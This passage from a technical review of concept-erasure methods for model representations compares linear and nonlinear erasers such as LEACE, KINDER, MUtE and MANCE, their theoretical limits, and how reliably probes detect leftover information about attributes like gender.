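*Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that a linear score can still tend to rank members of one group above members of another when the groups have equal averages. For example, suppose everyone in group B scores 0, while 90% of group A score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both averages are zero, but a random member of A outranks a random member of B 90% of the time.

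Real word embeddings also keep nonlinear information about gender after linear erasure. After INLP reduced linear accuracy to 49.3%, a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. After R-LACE, a similar network and a classifier with a Gaussian kernel both exceeded 90%. The Gaussian classifier had been at chance after INLP, so removing more directions, as INLP does, may also remove some nonlinear information, although the two experiments weren't identical. Both papers advise passing the edited vectors only to linear classifiers, such as a network's last layer, but a data owner who releases Z can't make a vendor follow that advice.

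Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, calls LEACE the state of the art in linear erasure and describes nonlinear erasure as an open challenge.

### Erasing a concept to see whether a model uses it

Researchers also use erasure to study how language models work. A probe can show that a layer contains information about grammar, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can erase the information, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the model's predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this test, called amnesic probing, in 2021. It requires more precise erasure than fairness does, because any other damage to the representation can look like evidence that the model uses the concept.

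*LEACE* repeats the test on BERT, with words' parts of speech (such as noun or verb) as the concept and guessing masked words as the task. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, compared with 17 for LEACE, and a linear probe could still predict the part of speech after INLP better than by guessing the most common one. The damage to BERT's predictions was greatest from editing layer 6 with INLP, while with LEACE it was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. Where BERT appeared to use parts of speech therefore depended on the erasure method.

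Editing one layer may not be enough, since later layers could recover the concept. The paper therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to every layer in order and fits each edit to the activations that the previous edits produce. The table shows the average number of bits a model needs to predict each byte of text, so lower is better. SAL is an older linear method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features.

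| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so *LEACE* concludes that the models rely heavily on linear information about parts of speech. It attributes SAL's larger effect to damage to other features. The LEACE method probably did some damage to other features too, because after scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only the frequencies of words and word pieces. Losing grammar alone shouldn't make a model worse than one that ignores context.

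A test that finds no effect is also hard to interpret, because the nonlinear layers after the edit could still use something like the exclusive-or. *LEACE* calls for tests on narrower concepts, with checks that the model's behaviour changes as expected. If scrubbing works poorly in practice, the paper recommends returning to methods that change how the model is trained. Its examples include Edwards and Storkey's adversary and Elazar and Goldberg's experiments.

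## What nonlinear concept erasure takes from the older methods and limits

Linear erasure does little damage to the representation Z because it only has to make the average of Z equal across groups. Nonlinear erasure has to equalize the average of every function of Z, because a nonlinear predictor can compute any of them. These include functions that output 1 when Z falls in some region and 0 otherwise, so Z must be equally likely to fall in any given region in both groups, which is marginal invariance. The older limits therefore apply, including the minimum error when base rates differ.

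### The most that perfect erasure can keep

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, ask how much an eraser can keep when it removes a concept completely. The aim is to keep as much information about X as possible subject to I(Z;S) = 0, where X is now a vector from a trained model. The privacy funnel approaches the same trade-off from the other side, by fixing how much of X to keep and minimising the leak. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that if Z is a deterministic function of X and independent of S, then

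I(X;Z) = H(X | S) − H(X | Z,S)

Z can therefore keep at most H(X | S), and it keeps that much when Z and S together determine X. The inequality in Bruno and Vaccaro's proof about the funnel gives the same limit when the leak is zero.

In Saillenfest's restatement, the 2025 paper makes two main assumptions. The vectors in each group must take the same number of values, with the same probabilities up to reordering, so that the encoder can match the values one to one. The groups must also have no values in common, so that X determines which matching the encoder should use.

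In the exam example, the second condition holds if the data include the group column, but the first fails. X is 1 for 56% of group A and 38% of group B, so the only deterministic encoder with no leak is a constant. If 40% of group B passed the final exam instead, X would be 1 for 44% of B. An encoder that leaves X unchanged for group A and flips it for group B would then give Z = 1 for 56% of each group. It would meet both conditions and keep 0.99 bits, the most possible. Yet Z would be useless for the task, because half of the people with each value of Z would pass the final exam.

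### Kernel measures of dependence

Several recent erasers use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is the MMD between the actual joint distribution of Z and S and the one they would have if independent. For two groups, with a kernel on S that is 1 for members of the same group and 0 otherwise, HSIC equals the squared MMD between the groups multiplied by 2·P(A)²·P(B)². It is therefore a rescaled version of the Variational Fair Autoencoder's penalty. In the exam example with Z = X, HSIC is 0.041/8, or about 0.005.

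Obliviator, a 2025 method by Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between Z and the concept while keeping the HSIC between Z and X high. It then solves an eigenvalue problem to decide which kernel features to keep, and repeats both steps. It can also use task labels. Simai and colleagues object to using HSIC to measure what Z keeps, because shrinking Z towards zero lowers its HSIC with X towards zero without losing any information. They argue that Obliviator's normalisation doesn't fully solve this problem.

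Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, project out differences between groups in kernel space:

1. Convert each vector into a long list of random cosine features that approximate a Gaussian kernel.
2. Keep a running average of these features for each group, called a prototype.
3. Find the directions in which the prototypes differ, and remove them from every vector.

The cleaned features go to the rest of the network, which can be trained at the same time. Cleaning makes the groups' average features equal, but as Zemel and colleagues' prototypes already showed, features with equal averages can still leak the group. With two mock exams, KINDER removes the whole leak by merging "passed both" with "failed both", as linear erasure did. With three equally accurate mock exams, the difference between the groups' average features involves all eight combinations of results. Removing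 one direction leaves eight distinct points, so the best attacker still guesses the group correctly 62% of the time, as before.

KINDER can also compare covariances and higher moments. Mogharabin and colleagues prove full independence only for two cases, when the chosen statistics are rich enough to distinguish the groups' distributions or when the groups differ by affine transformations of something independent of S. They say their method doesn't bypass the 2025 limits.

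On the biographies used to test INLP, KINDER raised accuracy at predicting professions from 80.9% to 81.9% and cut the largest gap in true-positive rates from 47.3 to 41.5 points. Erasure can't add information about professions, so the gain in accuracy must have another cause, perhaps that the classifier was given nonlinear features. LEACE had a smaller average gap than KINDER, at 14.5 points compared with 15.2.

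### A decoder that receives the concept

Simai and colleagues train an encoder to turn X into a shorter vector Z, and a decoder to rebuild X from Z and the concept. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a weight times the HSIC between Z and the concept. This is close to Louizos and colleagues' design, and Simai and colleagues say their contribution is the analysis of erasure rather than a new way to enforce independence. They also rescale every Z to length 1 before computing HSIC, which prevents an older failure where the encoder lowers the penalty by shrinking its output.

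The theorem assumes that X is produced by the concept and a remainder U that is independent of it, and that X determines both. If reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of the concept, Z keeps H(U) bits, the maximum possible. Training on a finite sample doesn't guarantee perfect reconstruction or independence.

After erasure on BERT's representations of the biographies, a new classifier predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, compared with 53.7% from always guessing "male". Profession accuracy was about 74%, down from 80.5% without erasure. At the same level of gender accuracy, Obliviator's profession accuracy was about 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. The advantage was smaller on tweets. When the task was to detect mentions of other users while hiding race, the new method only matched Obliviator trained with task labels, though it used none.

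The decoder can also change a concept instead of erasing it, if the user gives it a different value of S. Simai and colleagues used this to make text from the language model Qwen2.5-7B less toxic. The average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074, while a simpler method that matches means and covariances reached 0.078 with about the same relevance to the prompt.

Such a conversion is a true counterfactual only if the assumption about U is correct. In the mirrored exam example, the data fit a model in which U is 1 for people in A who passed the mock exam and people in B who failed it. Under that model, converting a person from A to B would turn a pass into a fail.

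### A separate map for each group

Saillenfest's method, MUtE, uses a different invertible map for each group, as Fair Normalizing Flows does, but builds the maps without gradient descent. It applies the same rotation to all the vectors, then transforms each coordinate to follow a standard normal distribution, separately for each group. It repeats these two steps 70 times on the biographies and 150 times on the tweets. Applying one group's map and then the inverse of the other's gives a counterfactual vector.

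Infinitely many maps can make the groups' distributions match, including the useless one in the mirrored example. MUtE favours maps that mostly shift one group towards the other, because language models often represent a concept as a direction. MUtE also has to predict each person's group from X, and it applies the wrong map to anyone it misclassifies. Saillenfest shows that these errors remove the guarantee that the distributions will match.

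On the biographies, MUtE lowered profession accuracy from 80.0% to 70.2% and the gap in true-positive rates from 0.164 to 0.091. An older nonlinear method, KRaM, reduced the gap further, to 0.056, but lowered accuracy to 51.2%. On tweets, KRaM and another older method, FaRM, were fairer and more accurate than MUtE.

Saillenfest also used the counterfactual vectors for data augmentation. A classifier trained on 50,000 original biographies and 50,000 counterfactuals had a true-positive gap of about 0.10, down from 0.17, and lost two to three points of accuracy. Turning the vectors back into text showed that the changes went beyond gender. For example, one counterfactual biography placed Mercyhurst College in South Carolina instead of Pennsylvania.

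### Following a classifier, but staying near the data

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, use a classifier to guide the edits, as INLP does. Their classifier is a neural network, so the direction of the edit differs from one vector to the next. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the direction in which a change to the vector would most affect the classifier's prediction.
2. Find the nearest unedited vectors, and keep only the part of that direction along which they vary.
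3. Move the vector in the resulting direction by at most a tenth of its average distance to those neighbours.

The method runs for 60 rounds and retrains the classifier every eight rounds. It stays close to natural vectors to avoid damaging other information. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most.

Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE++ in 119 settings. Thirty-nine of them paired each of 13 language models with each of three concepts: gender, safety, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The other 80 used 40 attributes of celebrity photographs, each with two sets of control attributes that the edit should preserve. In the language settings, accuracy on the control task could fall by up to three points. MANCE++ met this limit in 37 settings, and in 32 of those, a new classifier's accuracy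 was within half a point of what always guessing the larger class would achieve. Obliviator reached that level in 13 settings.

A version without the restriction to nearby directions did much worse, which Avitan and colleagues take as evidence for their idea. But that version also replaced the individual limit on each step with a single step size for all vectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction.

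### How well the tests detect leaks

| Method | What guides the erasure | What tests it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MANCE | Neural classifier of width 512, trained for 800 steps | Neural classifier of width 128, trained for 200 steps |
| MUtE | Each group's distribution, one coordinate at a time | Small neural classifier, trained for at most 20 passes |
| Simai and colleagues | HSIC | Best of three networks with five hidden layers, other types of classifier, and a test of independence |
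| KINDER | Average kernel features of each group | Mainly fairness gaps in later predictions |

MANCE's final classifier is weaker than the one that guides the edits, while researchers who attacked adversarial encoders had recommended the reverse. Avitan and colleagues also measured leakage on the test data as the edits progressed and reported the round closest to chance within the limit. Each language setting had 2,400 test examples, so the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about one point, twice the half-point margin they use to decide that a classifier is at chance. For photographs, with 300 test images, it is about three points. Choosing the best of many rounds makes measured leakage near zero more likely, an advantage LEACE doesn't get because it makes only one edit. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee that nobody can recover the concept.

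The paper's own results for MUtE show a gender leak that its probe did not detect. The probe predicted gender from the edited biographies with 53.2% accuracy, no better than always guessing the larger group. But the absolute differences between men's and women's shares of each predicted profession add up to 0.391. Half of that sum, 0.196, is the total variation distance between the two groups' predictions. Someone who saw only the predicted profession could therefore guess gender with about 60% accuracy, averaged over the two groups.

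Simai and colleagues' tests are the most thorough. On the tweets about mentions, a nearest-neighbour classifier recovered race with 57.3% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for a neural network. They also compared the HSIC of held-out data with its value after randomly shuffling the concept labels 500 times. If Z were independent of race, this test would wrongly reject independence in about one sample out of 20. It rejected independence in none of the samples of 1,000 tweets, but with 5,000 tweets per sample it did so in 13 of 20 samples for one task and 10 of 20 for the other. This suggests that a small dependence remains, which is easier to detect with more data.

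An attacker who knows the editing map may also be able to undo it. In the toxicity experiment, a new classifier predicted toxicity with 71.3% accuracy after the mean-and-covariance method, but 84.9% after inverting that method's map. The decoder's output can't be inverted in this way, but a classifier still reached 77.1% accuracy on it.

KINDER's fairness gaps don't measure leakage. Its theory and that of Simai and colleagues apply to whole populations under stated assumptions. None of the experiments described here includes a certificate like FARE's.

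The reported gains all come from the papers' own comparisons. Avitan and colleagues and Simai and colleagues each claim to beat Obliviator, but on different tests. For every method, Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs. The two main tables in *MANCE* also give conflicting results for Obliviator, which meets the one-point limit in 13 of the 39 language settings in one table and in all 39 in the other.

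### When the concept and the task are correlated

Simai and colleagues study correlation by simulating a concept that depends on one of three hidden variables to an adjustable degree. As the dependence grows, a probe's accuracy on the concept stays at chance, and Z gradually loses information about that variable but keeps the other two. In the toxicity experiment, they point out that a prompt's topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so complete erasure would have to remove some information about the topic. But they don't calculate the minimum loss of accuracy that the difference in base rates would cause.

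For the biographies, a rough calculation puts the highest possible average accuracy under full independence at about 86%. Before erasure, the differences between men's and women's shares of each predicted profession add up to 0.572, a total variation distance of 0.286. If their actual professions differ by the same amount, the two groups' error rates under full independence must add up to at least 29 percentage points. The reported accuracies of 70% to 76% are below the 86% limit, so the limit alone explains little of the loss. The gap may come from weak predictors, imperfect erasers or limits on what the original vectors reveal.

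The limit matters more for photographs. Avitan and colleagues deliberately include control attributes that are strongly correlated with the concept, such as wearing lipstick when the concept is being male, where the correlation has a magnitude of about 0.8. If roughly half of the photographs have each attribute, the share wearing lipstick differs by about 80 points between men and women. If the edited representation were fully independent of sex, a classifier could then detect lipstick with an average accuracy of at most 60% over the two groups. An edit that leaves lipstick detectable well above that level has not erased sex, even if a probe for sex performs at chance.
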